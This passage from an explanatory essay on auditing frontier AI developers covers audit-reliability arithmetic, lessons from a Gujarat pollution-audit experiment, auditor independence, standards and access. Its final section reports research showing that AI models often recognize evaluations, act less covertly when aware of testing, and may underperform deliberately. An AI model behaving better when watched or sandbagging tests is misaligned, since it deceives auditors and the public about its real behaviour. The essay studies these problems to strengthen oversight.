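| Catches 70% of false claims | 930 | 30 | 3.2% |

In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false and *d* is the share of false claims the auditor catches, then:

*chance that a passed claim is false = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)*

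The weaker auditor provides almost no information, but someone reading a clean report usually cannot tell which kind of auditor wrote it. If the public assumes that the auditor catches 70% of false claims when it catches only 10%, people will believe the risk is 3.2% when it is almost three times as high. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that audits could protect companies more than people applies to this case.

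A rough calculation from the Gujarat results shows how much an auditor's pass meant. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings truly exceeded the legal limit, as did about 34% of the readings that auditors passed. Under the new rules, about 38% of readings exceeded the limit, but only about 8% of passed readings did. These figures assume that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as above it. A pass was therefore weak evidence of compliance under the old rules and fairly strong evidence under the new ones.

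Repeating a weak audit helps only if each audit has a fresh chance of finding the problem. If independent audits each catch 10% of false claims, five clean reports would lower the chance that a claim is false from 10% to about 6.2%. If the company hid the same test log from the auditor every year, five clean reports would be no stronger evidence than one.

A strong auditor can also deter false claims, as the experiment deterred some pollution. If developers expected an auditor to catch 70% of false claims and so made half as many, the risk that a claim was false despite a clean report would be about 1.6%, half the earlier figure.

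Auditors can also reject true claims. If the stronger auditor rejected 5% of true claims, it would reject 45 of them along with 70 false ones, so 39% of its rejections would be wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence.

### Who could audit a frontier developer?

There is no official count of the organizations qualified to audit a frontier developer. California's registry of AI auditors may help, but the state has until 2029 to open it. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first, because few firms combine audit experience, AI safety expertise and independence. It suggests that companies already auditing cybersecurity could acquire the necessary expertise before 2028.

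AI safety specialists mostly evaluate models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to audits, but they did not check whether the company complied with a state law. Homewood and colleagues proposed partnerships with accounting firms, which could fill this gap.

Few companies would need an audit, so a dozen capable teams might be enough, but such a small market makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor with two clients that pay the same amount would lose half its income if one left. The Gujarat experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year, and each team could serve up to 15 plants. If only three or four firms could audit AI developers, random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a strict auditor, but officials would have few replacements for a bad one.

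*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The nonprofit could repeat a sample of each auditor's checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

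### Standards, access and timing

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls the standards for how companies and assessors should work together "nascent". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to check against. For a compliance audit, the developer's framework provides many of these expectations, but it does not specify how much evidence the auditor should demand. A useful standard might require the auditor to see the dated log of every test that the developer promised to finish before release. Those logs would expose the late biological-weapon test in the earlier example, but a manager's written assurance would not.

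To check more than paperwork, auditors also need access to material that companies guard closely, such as details of how they train their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having auditors work on company premises, showing the most sensitive material to only a few of them, and using AI to summarize or analyze what is too sensitive to share directly. But if that AI were the developer's own model, the auditor would be relying on the company's product for evidence about the company.

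An accurate audit can also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and review a company again after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, which may cover several models. But findings about past events remain valid. For example, an auditor can still establish in November that a developer released a model in March before finishing its tests.

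Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before 2028. Developers could then find out how well audits work before they become compulsory. If they published the results, officials could also see what auditors managed to check and where developers refused access.

### Models that recognize a test

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so a plant could run its pollution filters that day and turn them off afterward. The colleges' visits were unannounced, so they were harder to prepare for. An AI model can create a similar problem even if nobody at the company intends to cheat. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, an honest auditor's accurate report can still mislead the public.

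*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell test material from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, scored 0.83, which means that, given one random test and one random real record, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are more capable and may well be better at this.

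Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of being evaluated. METR raised the same concern in its 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6.

This problem is most serious for a claim that a model will not deceive its developer, because the evidence is largely the model's own behavior. It can also affect claims about capabilities if a model deliberately performs badly in tests. It matters much less for a claim that the company finished its tests before release, since the auditor can check that against dated records.

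To check claims about a model's behaviour, the closest an auditor can come to an unannounced factory visit is examining what the model did during ordinary work. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they read transcripts from OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor should choose which transcripts to read, because the company could leave out the worst ones.
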